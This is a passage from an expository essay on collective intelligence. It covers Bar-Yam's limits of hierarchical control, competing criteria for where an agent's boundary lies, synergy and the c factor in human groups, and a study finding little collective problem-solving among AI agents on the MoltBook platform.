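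Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's 2025 paper describes a hierarchy of seven people: a leader, two managers, and two workers under each manager. Each person's behaviour consists of three variables, which can be 1 bit each. If everybody copies the leader, the complexity profile is 3 bits at every scale up to 7. Alternatively, the leader could decide one variable for everyone, each manager a second for their team of three, and each person the third for themselves. The leader, who isn't in either team, would also decide their own second variable.

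| Scale | Everyone copies the leader | Some decisions left to managers and workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 11 bits |
| 2 and 3 | 3 bits at each | 3 bits at each |
| 4 to 7 | 3 bits at each | 1 bit at each |
| Sum | 21 bits | 21 bits |

The second arrangement is far more varied in what individuals do, but simpler in what the whole organisation does together. Bar-Yam's limit therefore applies to coordination. An organisation can be much more complex than its leader as long as most of that complexity lies in what people do separately.

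Lateral links, through which people coordinate directly, lift the limit because no single person has to handle all the messages. Bar-Yam compares them to the connections between neurons. A brain can be more complex than any one of its neurons, which would be impossible if a single neuron had to pass on every signal. In subdivided neural networks, such links seem to work best at intermediate strength, and Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam expect the same of human organisations. If people influence each other too strongly, they all end up doing or thinking the same thing, and if they hardly influence each other, they can't coordinate.

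Bar-Yam uses the limits of central control to explain how organisations have changed through history. In ancient empires, soldiers and slaves did simple, repetitive work, so one person could direct many others. As work became more varied, each manager could supervise fewer people, and organisations added layers of management. Each layer simplified the information on its way up and added detail to the orders on their way down. This helped until the organisation's collective behaviour became too complex for one person to direct. Bar-Yam thinks this happened in the late twentieth century and explains the fall of communist governments and the removal of middle managers from large companies.

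His best example is the food supply of a big city, which may have thousands of supermarkets and tens of thousands of restaurants, all with different needs that change from day to day. A central planner couldn't keep track of them and would have to offer only a few products in a few shops, which Bar-Yam says is what happened under communism. In Ashby's terms, the planner reduces H(Y) instead of increasing H(X). This satisfies the law, and companies that sell standard products do the same thing, but people who want something else go without.

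### Where the limit can move

The weakest premise is that all coordination passes through the controller. Separate departments can also coordinate by responding to the same thing, as ants do when they follow a scent trail. If it rains, two building crews in the same town may both stop work without hearing from each other or from head office. In a simpler example from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, thermostats in two rooms that always get cold together switch together even if no wire connects them, and the complexity profile is the same with or without the wire.

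A controller can also give instructions in advance. A small office might spend a year on a railway timetable that then coordinates thousands of trains a day with few further orders. Bar-Yam accepts that a manager can specify a repetitive job once for a long period. The office still had to produce all the information in the timetable, so the inequality holds if Z covers the whole year. The limit restricts how quickly a central controller can change what everyone does together. This fits Bar-Yam's emphasis on fast-changing products and markets, but it is a narrower claim than that central control can't produce complex behaviour.

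The limit depends on the controller. *Complexity Rising* mostly compares organisations with a single human being, while Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's 2019 article refers to the complexity of the group of people at the top. A committee can handle more than one person can, but its members have to coordinate, so the centre becomes a small network. A machine that could take in and send out more information than a person would also raise the limit. Bar-Yam doubts that a computer program could allocate a country's oil, because the calculation is very hard and it would often be impossible to get all the data in and out. These are serious practical problems, but they concern particular computers and economies. The argument sets no maximum size for a controller, which matters because some writers use it against the possibility of a single superintelligence.

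Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam add that choosing the right responses is much harder than having enough of them. If a system has 10 possible responses for 10 situations, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to pair them up. Selecting one of these takes about 22 bits, while selecting the response to any one situation takes only 3.3 bits. But a controller that learns after each attempt whether the response was right can work through the situations one at a time, making at most 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 mistakes. The number of possible pairings therefore exaggerates the difficulty when feedback is quick and clear, but it is a better guide when a wrong decision takes years to become apparent.

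The multi-scale law is also only a necessary condition for success. It can be used to prove that a system will fail but not that it will succeed, because a system with plenty of suitable responses may still choose the wrong ones. This applies to networks too. Showing that a central planner can't feed a city doesn't show that a network will, and a market in which everyone copies everyone else can crash. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that no type of hierarchy is inherently better than any other, and that the best one is the one whose complexity profile fits its tasks.

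The historical part of the argument is the least exact. The summary of *Complexity Rising* describes its main observation as "qualitative", and Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam acknowledge that nobody has precisely calculated the profiles in their own social examples, but argue that rough estimates are enough when the mismatch is large. This is reasonable for the sofas but harder to apply to the Soviet economy, which also had poor incentives and very high military spending. The theory would be easier to test if someone estimated the complexity of an organisation's tasks and then predicted whether its hierarchy would fail.

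### Civilisation as an organism

Bar-Yam concludes that human civilisation is a single organism, capable of more complex behaviour than any individual human. He cites local events that had worldwide effects, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, which interrupted the supply of products to other countries. But these examples show only that people depend on each other. He thinks civilisation is more complex than a person because networks have been replacing hierarchies. He reasons that a hierarchy can't coordinate behaviour more complex than its controller, so humanity's joint behaviour must have become more complex than any individual's.

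A strict hierarchy will fail if joint behaviour becomes too complex for one person, but it can also fail for other reasons, and people may prefer networks just because they are faster or cheaper. The move from hierarchies to networks therefore doesn't show that joint behaviour has become that complex. That conclusion is still plausible, since the food supply of one large city probably involves more coordinated detail than any person could produce, and most people would accept this without a theory of hierarchies.

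The multi-scale law can't settle the comparison between a person and a civilisation either, because it compares a system with the environment it responds to. A person and a civilisation have different parts, and how complex each one looks depends on how someone divides it. *Complexity Rising* uses the complexity visible at the scale of one human being as its reference level, which is a natural choice for a human observer but not the only possible one.

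Bar-Yam thinks it would be unwise to decide social policy from general considerations, because individuals can't fully understand the civilisation they belong to. He allows for partial understanding, and suggests that people can at least identify the scale at which a problem needs a response. His warning also applies to his own case against central planning, which is a general consideration about policy.

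Even if civilisation is more complex than a person, it is not necessarily more intelligent. Bar-Yam's examples of complex large-scale behaviour include weather and boiling water, neither of which solves problems. A storm system may well take more information to describe than anything a person does in a day. Ashby's law implies that a system must be complex to deal with many different problems, but a complex system may not be able to deal with any. Finding out whether humanity is more intelligent than its members requires comparing the problems they can solve, as in Heylighen's definition of collective intelligence. The complexity profile can help with part of this comparison by showing that a problem needs coordination at a scale that no individual, or set of people working separately, can provide.

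## Where one intelligence ends and another begins

The Legg-Hutter measure scores an agent only after someone has decided what counts as part of the agent. A complexity profile has the same limitation, because it describes whatever system the observer has picked out. Several researchers have looked for criteria that would find the boundary. The criteria agree on easy cases such as a bacterium, but not on an ant colony, a company, or a person whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

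### What the agent-environment model takes as given

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that the agent-environment model leaves out the part of intelligence they most want to explain, which is how an agent forms. The model starts with an existing environment and an agent that already has a boundary, goals and some ability to learn. The engineer who finds the loose joint was once a single cell, and the model doesn't describe how that cell developed into someone who can inspect bridges.

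The same applies to goals. Weinbaum and Veitas point out that setting a goal means defining a problem, so when an agent is given its goals, someone else has already done part of the work. Someone had to notice that the footbridge swayed and decide that this mattered. They also reject as absurd the idea of giving the agent a universal goal that covers all others, since any action that served some of those goals would work against the rest.

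Their third complaint is that the agent can learn while the environment can only follow rules fixed from the start. They conclude that the model excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals may form during the interaction. That conclusion is too strong. An environment in the Legg-Hutter sum can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so it could contain another program that learns and changes its aims.

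A measure also doesn't have to explain where the thing it measures came from. A stopwatch can time a runner without explaining where her speed comes from. The missing boundary is a more serious problem than the missing history, because the score depends on whether we treat the engineer or her firm as the agent.

### Individuals in the making

Weinbaum and Veitas propose to study individuation, the process by which a bounded individual forms out of interacting parts. They take the idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who saw an individual as a temporary stage that still has unused possibilities for change. Their example is two people arguing. The two may settle some points, which then become a stable part of their relationship. Unsettled points may later bring them closer or end the relationship. The earlier *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) quotes Simondon's simplest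 case, a crystal growing in a saturated liquid, where each layer of molecules serves as the pattern for the next.

At many levels, individuals combine to form the individuals of the next level. The parts and the wholes they form influence each other. The parts resist some changes, which limits what they can form together, and a kind of part becomes more common if larger wholes often use it. For example, social pressure can cause a person stress that affects their organs and cells, while a cell that turns cancerous can disable a person and leave others to care for them.

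Weinbaum and Veitas describe three phases, although they say the division is mainly for teaching. In the first, some members of a population happen to affect each other more than they affect the rest. In a room where people speak different languages, for example, they soon talk mostly to those who share their own. Repeated contact strengthens these links, much as in Hebb's rule, and sharpens the boundary between the group and the rest. Nothing maintains the boundary yet, so it can disappear as easily as it formed.

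In the second phase, the interactions close into a loop that keeps itself going, like those in Heylighen's account of nesting. In a cell, for example, the chemistry builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together. If one process fails, the whole may fall apart. The loop gives the individual a perspective, because some events now help to keep it going and others threaten it. On this account, goals come from the loop and don't need a designer.

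In the third phase the identity drifts. There is always some loop, but it isn't always the same one. A firm might replace one employee or product at a time, and after fifty years have none of the people or products it started with. Weinbaum and Veitas think most individuals are like this, and that something with a seemingly fixed identity is changing very slowly.

They call the whole process "open-ended intelligence" and think that natural evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. They also attribute a limited intelligence to stars, rivers and weather systems, because these are individuals that formed in the same general way. Used this broadly, the word "intelligence" no longer distinguishes things that solve problems from things that merely last. Their account of how boundaries form could be right even if nobody called the process intelligent.

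### Four lamps

For the first phase, Weinbaum and Veitas offer a measure that the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman developed for groups of neurons. The integration of a group S is the sum of its members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the group as a whole:

I(S) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(S)

The cluster index divides this by the mutual information between the group and everything else in the population:

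CI(S) = I(S) / MI(S; rest)

A group has a high index if its members share a lot of information with each other and little with outsiders.

Suppose four lamps, A, B, C and D, stand in a row, and each is on half the time. A and B are in the same state nine times in ten, as are C and D. B and C match only three times in four, and lamps that are not neighbours are related only through the lamps between them. The integration of two lamps is their mutual information, which is 0.53 bits for A and B. The pair A and B has an entropy of 1.47 bits, as does the pair C and D, and all four lamps together have 2.75 bits. The two pairs share 1.47 + 1.47 − 2.75 = 0.19 bits of information. Dividing 0.53 by 0.19 gives an index of about 2.8 for A and B.

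| Group | Integration | Mutual information with the rest | Cluster index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (or C and D) | 0.53 bits | 0.19 bits | 2.8 |
| B and C | 0.19 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.2 |
| A and D | 0.08 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.1 |
| A, B and C (or B, C and D) | 0.72 bits | 0.53 bits | 1.4 |
| Any single lamp | 0 | 0.53 or 0.60 bits | 0 |
| All four lamps | 1.25 bits | 0 | undefined |

Weinbaum and Veitas take an index far above 1 as a sign of a distinct cluster, and an index of 1 or less as a sign that there is none. The pairs at the two ends of the row score highest, which matches how the example was set up. But the groups of three also score above 1, although each cuts through a strong link.

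Villani, Roli and colleagues (2015), in *The search for candidate relevant subsets of variables in complex systems*, explain that the index changes with the size of a group, so a pair and a trio can't be compared directly. They instead compare each group with groups of the same size in a random system. Even then, a good cluster usually contains a slightly smaller good cluster, and they concede that there may be no clear answer to which is "more relevant". Four lamps have 15 possible groups and a hundred lamps have more than 10³⁰, so for large systems they also have to limit themselves to a sample.

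The last two rows of the table show that the index can only find individuals that are both divided and open. A single lamp always has zero integration, so something undivided can never be a cluster. All four lamps together have nothing outside them to share information with, so the index divides by zero, as it would for any closed system. Villani and colleagues set such cases aside for separate analysis. This limit follows from the formula and isn't evidence that an undivided or closed intelligence couldn't exist.

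Like mutual information, the index doesn't distinguish influence from correlation, so two clocks set by the same radio signal would score highly as a cluster. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that the measure doesn't show whether parts affect each other in both directions, or what their signals mean to them.

A magnet is highly integrated but not intelligent, so Weinbaum and Veitas add a second quantity, "operational complexity", which is meant to measure how many different things the group can do. They write that independent parts have the most of it. The idea is sensible, but their formula doesn't capture it. It averages the mutual information between each group of parts and the rest, which gives 0 for four independent lamps and 2 bits for four lamps that are always in the same state.

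### Blankets within blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues look for a boundary that stands between the inside and the outside. A Markov blanket is a set of states with the property that, once you know them, the outside gives you no further information about the inside. If μ is the inside, η the outside and b the blanket, then

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b)

The obvious candidate for a cell's boundary is its membrane, since the outside affects the interior only through it. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) defines a thing by what it is not connected to, and gives the example of air temperature, which acts directly on the skin but not on the internal organs.

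In the row of lamps, anyone who knows the state of B learns nothing more about A from C and D. Lamp A with B as its blanket is therefore one thing, separate from C and D. But A and B with C as their blanket also count as one thing, separate from D. The strength of the links makes no difference, so this criterion gives no reason to prefer the first grouping to the second.

Blankets can also be nested. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) describe cells with blankets forming organs with blankets of their own, which form organisms and perhaps larger groups. A blanket can extend past the skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles it traps with tiny hairs, and Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its boundary because it couldn't survive there without them.

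Even simple systems can have a blanket, though. Two pendulum clocks that hang from the same movable beam affect each other only through the beam, so the beam is a blanket between them. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore add that an autonomous system must be able to choose between actions according to their likely consequences. This excludes pendulums, but it means that agents are now identified mostly by the extra condition rather than by the blanket. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make the related criticism that candles, power grids and organisms may all fit this kind of statistical description, which doesn't show which of them produce their own boundaries.

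Researchers also disagree about how common Markov blankets are. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites mathematical results that almost every system with enough variables has a blanket, provided that the blanket can be approximate. This counters the charge that Friston's theory applies to too few things, but makes the theory less useful for finding where one thing ends.

Pearson's *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) describes a direct test in a computer simulation of two reacting chemicals, where round spots grow, divide, compete and die, a little like living things. Pearson measured the average concentration of one chemical inside each spot and just outside it, in about 96,000 observations, and took the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. If the flow separated the inside from the outside, fixing it should have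 removed the dependence between them, but the dependence rose by 73%.

This happens because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If you know that two numbers differ by three, learning one of them reveals the other. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow, the dependence fell by only about a fifth. A band of surrounding fluid as thick as the spot's radius separated the inside from what lay beyond, but Pearson notes that this would happen in any medium with short-range effects. The test used simple averages, so it doesn't rule out some other blanket. It does show that a visible edge isn't necessarily a statistical one, even if everything has to cross it.

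### What the cells are trying to build

Michael Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, defines a self as the set of parts that work together towards particular goals, in the engineering sense of states that a system acts to restore after a disturbance. The size of the self is the distance in space and time over which it can detect events and try to change them, which Levin calls its "cognitive light cone". A tick responds to what is next to it, a dog remembers a great deal but plans very little, and some people worry about what will happen to the sun.

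Groups of cells have goals that are too large for any one cell. A salamander that loses a leg grows a new one and stops when the leg is complete, although no cell has a record of what a leg is. If researchers move a tadpole's eyes and jaws to the wrong places, the parts travel by unusual routes until they form a largely normal frog face. This is good evidence for a goal, because a fixed sequence of movements would have produced a deformed frog.

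Levin explains cancer as a self that shrinks from an organ to a single cell. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals and together maintain an organ for decades. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours goes back to looking after itself and treats the rest of the body as its environment. In tadpole experiments he cites, changing the voltage of certain cells made normal pigment cells spread like a cancer, without any genetic damage. The opposite change in voltage stopped human cancer genes from causing tumours. These experiments support the importance of electrical signals, but a biologist could accept them without accepting Levin's idea of selves.

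The selves in this theory overlap. A cell, an organ and an animal can each have their own goals, which sometimes conflict, and Levin sees no need to decide which of them is the real individual. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) add that a light cone has more dimensions than space and time, so one can't always rank two selves by size. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over long distances but looks only a short time ahead.

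This criterion requires experiments. Someone who only recorded the four lamps could calculate every cluster index but couldn't identify a goal. They would have to switch a lamp off by hand and see whether the others did anything to turn it back on. A thermostat with a heater would pass such a test, so on Levin's account it is a very small self.

### An ant colony, a split brain and a company

An ant colony can count as one individual by all three criteria. Its members affect each other much more than they affect ants from the next nest, so the colony should have a high cluster index. But if the weather makes both colonies start foraging at the same hour, the mutual information between them rises and the index falls, although neither colony has changed. Groups within the colony, such as the ants looking after the young, would also form clusters.

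The colony's Markov blanket is harder to find because a colony has no skin. Foragers belong to the blanket because they bring in food and information, but ants change jobs during their lives, and the blanket would change with them. The scent trails would probably be part of it too, like the water boatman's bubbles, because some of the traffic between nest and food passes through them. Levin's criterion gives the clearest answer. He describes termites repairing a damaged nest as a kind of regeneration, and an ant colony that rebuilds its nest or replaces lost foragers is pursuing goals that can outlast any worker. By this criterion, the trails are the colony's tools, much as notes are an engineer's tools.

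The second case comes from a treatment for severe epilepsy, in which surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, patients shown a picture that reached only the right half often said they had seen nothing, while their left hand picked out the matching object. Speech usually depends on the left half, and the right half controls the left hand. The separation is not complete. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two such patients could indicate, in words or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides.

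After the operation, less information passes between the halves, so each half should have a higher cluster index. The person as a whole can still be a cluster, since the halves share a brainstem, a bloodstream and a view of the same room. The operation therefore moves a patient some way from one individual towards two, without a point at which the number changes. Under the blanket criterion, the person contains two halves both before and after the operation, which only makes the blanket between them smaller by cutting fibres that formed part of it.

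By Levin's criterion, the number of selves changes with the task. When the patient walks across a room, both halves work towards the same place, so there is one self. Some patients have found one hand undoing a button the other had just fastened, which looks more like two selves with different goals. Each side has its own hand, unlike Builder and Wrecker, so neither has to give way.

The criteria differ most when applied to a company. Suppose the footbridge engineer spends all day on the phone with the client's staff and hardly ever speaks to her own firm's accountants. Cluster indices would group her with the client's staff and leave out the accountants. The firm's legal boundary might not appear at all.

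*An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* describes organisations, and even nations, as large Markov blankets. Taken strictly, this is hard to believe. Employees go home, read the news and talk to friends at other firms, so almost all of them are in direct contact with the outside. They would have to be part of the blanket, which would leave hardly anyone inside it.

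Levin would draw a firm's boundary around whoever works towards its goals. That might include a loyal supplier and exclude an employee who steals from the till, because the thief treats the firm as surroundings, as a cancer cell treats the rest of the body. A court would instead count the thief as an employee until someone ended the contract, and the supplier as a separate company.

### A boundary for a purpose

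The court's answer serves a different purpose, so it isn't a mistake. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference, which includes a boundary. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, someone studying a program that learns with a neural network could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the program's best strategy may depend on that choice.

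Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes too far. They also suggest that a good frame might be one that helps to predict or explain what happens, and facts limit which frames can do that. Someone who wants to know whether the bridge will be repaired can treat the firm as one agent with one aim. Treating the engineer's left hand and the client's cat as one agent would not help them predict anything. Some boundaries suit a given purpose better than others, and a boundary that suits it well enough justifies speaking of one agent.

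Weinbaum and Veitas hold that an individual's identity depends on the relations among its parts and not on an outside observer. But their index still requires someone to choose which variables to record, how often to record them, and how high the index must be. Some supporters of Markov blankets accept such choices more readily. *The empire strikes back* (2021) defends treating the theory as a modelling tool, and *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests adding whatever features a particular kind of boundary needs, such as self-production for living things.

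A thing can have vague edges and still clearly exist. No exact line separates a mountain from the plain, yet a climber at the summit is certainly on the mountain. Similarly, it may be unclear whether a lost forager still belongs to its colony, or when the air in the engineer's lungs becomes part of her, but this doesn't cast doubt on whether the colony or the engineer exists.

The split brain and the company raise a different difficulty, because each has several reasonable boundaries, all of which may be quite sharp. A summit can belong to both a mountain and a mountain range, so someone who asks how many there are has to say whether they are counting mountains or ranges. Similarly, "one firm" and "three people" can both be correct answers to the question of how many intelligences worked on the footbridge.

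This reply works for agents because we use the word "agent" to predict and explain what something does. It doesn't obviously work for experience, which Levin's theory doesn't cover. If each half of a split brain had its own feelings, there would be two subjects who could suffer, even if the patient's doctor, employer and bank all had good reasons to treat the patient as one person.

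## When a group outperforms its best member

A separate intelligence needs abilities of its own as well as a boundary. Four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, but they are only adding their strength together. A group has an intelligence of its own if working together makes it better at solving problems than its members are, which can mean better than the average member or better than the best one. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) calls these weak and strong synergy. Heylighen's definition of collective intelligence is closer to strong synergy, because it compares a group with everything its members would find separately.

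Strong synergy is hard to achieve. Meslec and colleagues asked 146 Romanian students to imagine that their plane had crashed in northern Canada, and to rank twelve items by importance for survival. The students did this alone and then in groups of about three. Each ranking got one penalty point for every place an item was away from its position on an expert list. On average, the 48 groups did 0.2 points worse than their average member and 5.5 points worse than their best member.

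The best member is a harsh standard because that person is identified only after scoring. If three equally good students partly guess, one will probably be luckier than the others, and the group has to beat that student's luck as well as their skill. A fairer test would identify the best member on one problem and compare the group with that person on the next.

### Three guesses

A group can easily beat its average member. Suppose three people guess how many bolts hold a footbridge together. The true number is 100, and they guess 80, 100 and 150.

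| | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80 | 400 | 900 |
| Second person | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Third person | 150 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Average | 110 | about 967 | about 867 |

If the group uses the mean guess of 110, its squared error is 10² = 100. This is exactly the difference between the two averages in the last row, and the same relationship holds for any set of guesses. Let t be the true value, gᵢ each person's guess and m the mean guess. Each person's error consists of their distance from the mean and the mean's own error:

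gᵢ − t = (gᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(gᵢ − t)² = (gᵢ − m)² + 2(gᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now take the average over everyone in the group. The distances gᵢ − m add up to zero, because m is the mean, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging the rest gives

(m − t)² = average of (gᵢ − t)² − average of (gᵢ − m)²

The squared error of a group's mean guess is the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Variance can't be negative, so the mean guess never does worse than the average member, and it does better whenever the guesses differ.

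The equation doesn't include the best member's error. In the example, the second person is exactly right, and the mean is less accurate than that person's guess. With guesses of 90, 95 and 115, the mean is exactly right and more accurate than any single guess, because the low and high errors cancel out. More varied guesses don't always make the mean more accurate. If the third person in the first example had guessed 120 instead of 150, the variance would have fallen from 867 to 267, but the average squared error would have fallen from 967 to 267, and the mean would have been exactly 100.

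None of this requires the three people to meet. A clerk could collect their guesses by post, so weak synergy alone doesn't show that a group thinks together. Similarly, in the survival exercise, averaging the members' positions for each item can't give more penalty points than the average member gets. The students' discussions did no better than averaging guarantees.

A group that votes can outperform its best member without any discussion. Millhouse and colleagues summarise a talk by the biologist James Marshall on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about yes-or-no decisions. If members judge independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote is more reliable than any individual. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group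 of a hundred and one.

Both conditions matter. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its expert. If all three rely on the same misprinted drawing, their majority vote is no more reliable than one person's judgment.

### A general factor in groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single score for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) studied whether groups working together have a similar score.

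Their two experiments involved 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Each member had taken an intelligence test beforehand, and at the end each group played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

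Factor analysis finds the single score per group that best accounts for the differences between groups across all the tasks. In the first experiment, this score accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next-best independent score for 18%. In a second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%. In tests of individuals, the first score usually accounts for 30 to 50%.

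The 43% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it reflects fairly weak correlations between the tasks. If five tasks had nothing in common, each score would still account for about a fifth of the variance. If every pair of tasks had the same correlation r, the first score would account for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, which is 42% when r is 0.28.

Woolley and colleagues call the score *c*, for collective intelligence. It correlated at 0.52 with groups' results at draughts, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the highest individual score. In the second experiment, groups finished by designing a building under strict rules, and *c* again predicted their results while members' intelligence did not. When 63 people did the same task alone, their intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33.

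With both experiments combined, *c* correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the highest individual score (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), a skill Woolley and colleagues call social sensitivity. In the groups where the researchers used electronic badges to measure who spoke, *c* was lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

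These results don't concern strong synergy. A group could be above average on every task and still do worse than its best member on each. *Collective intelligence in teams* therefore treats research on *c* and on synergy as separate streams. A high *c* means a group is consistently good compared with other groups, which could be because it works well together or simply because it has able members.

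### Members' ability or the way they work together

*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) supports the second explanation. In three experiments with 312 people, members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect.

The disagreement may come partly from the choice of tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester point out in *g versus c* (2021) that the strongest correlations in Bates and Gupta's experiments involved tasks that resemble ordinary intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters and completing patterns. Groups whose members are good at such tests will also be good at them together. Woolley and colleagues also used tasks such as planning a shopping trip and typing, where individual test scores may matter less.

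Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, raise a different objection. They reanalysed six earlier samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried, which would make the tasks look more closely related than they are, because a group that makes no effort does badly at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, reply that the data don't support the effort explanation and that their critics misread how strongly the factor was linked to the tasks.

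Rowe and colleagues combined the evidence available up to 2019. Across eight samples with 857 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, so it explained about 7% of the variance. In the five samples that also measured members' intelligence, the average member's intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance. However, three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found an average correlation of 0.28 for members' intelligence. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Every attempt to reproduce *c* that involved Woolley or her co-authors succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. LSE Business Review's *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes one of the independent failures, in groups that worked online.

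*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis, came from Woolley's side. It pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, which also predicted performance on other tasks. The best predictor of the factor was how the group collaborated, followed by members' skill and then the group's composition. It is not surprising that collaboration was more closely related to the result, since it can only be observed while a group is working, whereas skill can be tested in advance.

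Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and found three narrower factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, underneath the general one. The reanalysis makes the idea more detailed but adds no data from new groups.

There is fairly good evidence that some groups are consistently better than others, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from the group itself rather than its members. A direct test would be to reshuffle the same people into new groups and see whether those from high-scoring groups tend to raise the scores of their new groups. If they did, the group's apparent intelligence would mostly be that of its members.

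### Two million AI agents

MoltBook is a social network where AI agents write posts, comment and vote without a script. By April 2026 it had over two million agents, which makes it a natural place to look for collective intelligence that nobody designed. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for it by planting their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, that posted problems for the others to respond to.

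They define collective intelligence as strong synergy:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the result that member i achieves alone, g is the result of the group, and I is the way its members interact. The group must beat its best member without a predefined hierarchy or procedure, so the definition excludes designed teams of AI agents. Li and colleagues credit this definition to Woolley and colleagues, although *c* involves no comparison with the best member.

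The test has three tiers, and each lower tier checks an ability that the tier above it requires. Tier I tests joint reasoning with 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Tier II tests whether agents combine information from several sources. For example, a post might ask how many points a girl named Ara scored in four years of basketball, while separate comments give the number of games she plays a year (40) and the points she scores per game (21). In Tier III, agents only have to continue counting from the last number in a thread.

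| Tier | Posts | Posts with any reply | Replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: hard questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | 111 | in the replies to 4 posts |
| II: school arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 (10%) | 17 | 11 replies |
| III: counting | 50 | 15 (30%) | 17 | 6 replies |

For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the Tier I questions to two of the models that many of the agents ran on. Even with extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, while MoltBook produced a correct answer to 0.19%. On the 35 questions that received replies, the models got five and seven right, respectively. At least one MoltBook reply was right on four of these questions, but the thread as a whole reached the right answer on only three, so the discussion did not improve on the agents' individual answers.

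Li and colleagues also tested whether the discussions were useful as hints. They removed the replies that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models. With these hints, three models did better, one did the same and five did worse. No score changed by more than four questions out of 35, and much of this may be chance, since GPT-5.2 got five of these questions right in one run without hints and three in another.

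Most replies to the hard questions were praise, small talk or something irrelevant, and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning. In Tier II, however, 11 of the 12 agents that tried to solve a problem succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are capable enough but interact too little. Their data from the rest of the platform support this, since popular posts attracted more agents but threads seldom went beyond one round of replies.

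This convincingly describes MoltBook, but it is little evidence of what two million agents could do if they tried. The agents had little reason to answer a stranger's exam question, and many people on a human network would ignore one too, though Li and colleagues didn't make that comparison. In Tier I, 98.4% of the posts got no reply, which shows that even a very large crowd doesn't automatically become a group.

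### Which kinds of interaction help

MoltBook supports the most basic condition, that members have to read and use each other's contributions. But more contact isn't always better. Millhouse and colleagues also summarise a talk by the biologist Anna Dornhaus about bees that can either search for food themselves or wait for a scout to report. In a small colony, waiting can take longer than searching, but in a large one some scout will probably find food soon, so communication is more useful.

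Contact can also spread mistakes. If the three people guessing the number of bolts talk first, and the one who believes it is 150 is the most confident, all three may say 150. The variance then falls to zero, and the group's squared error rises from 100 to 2,500. Writing down the guesses before the discussion would preserve the differences that make averaging useful.

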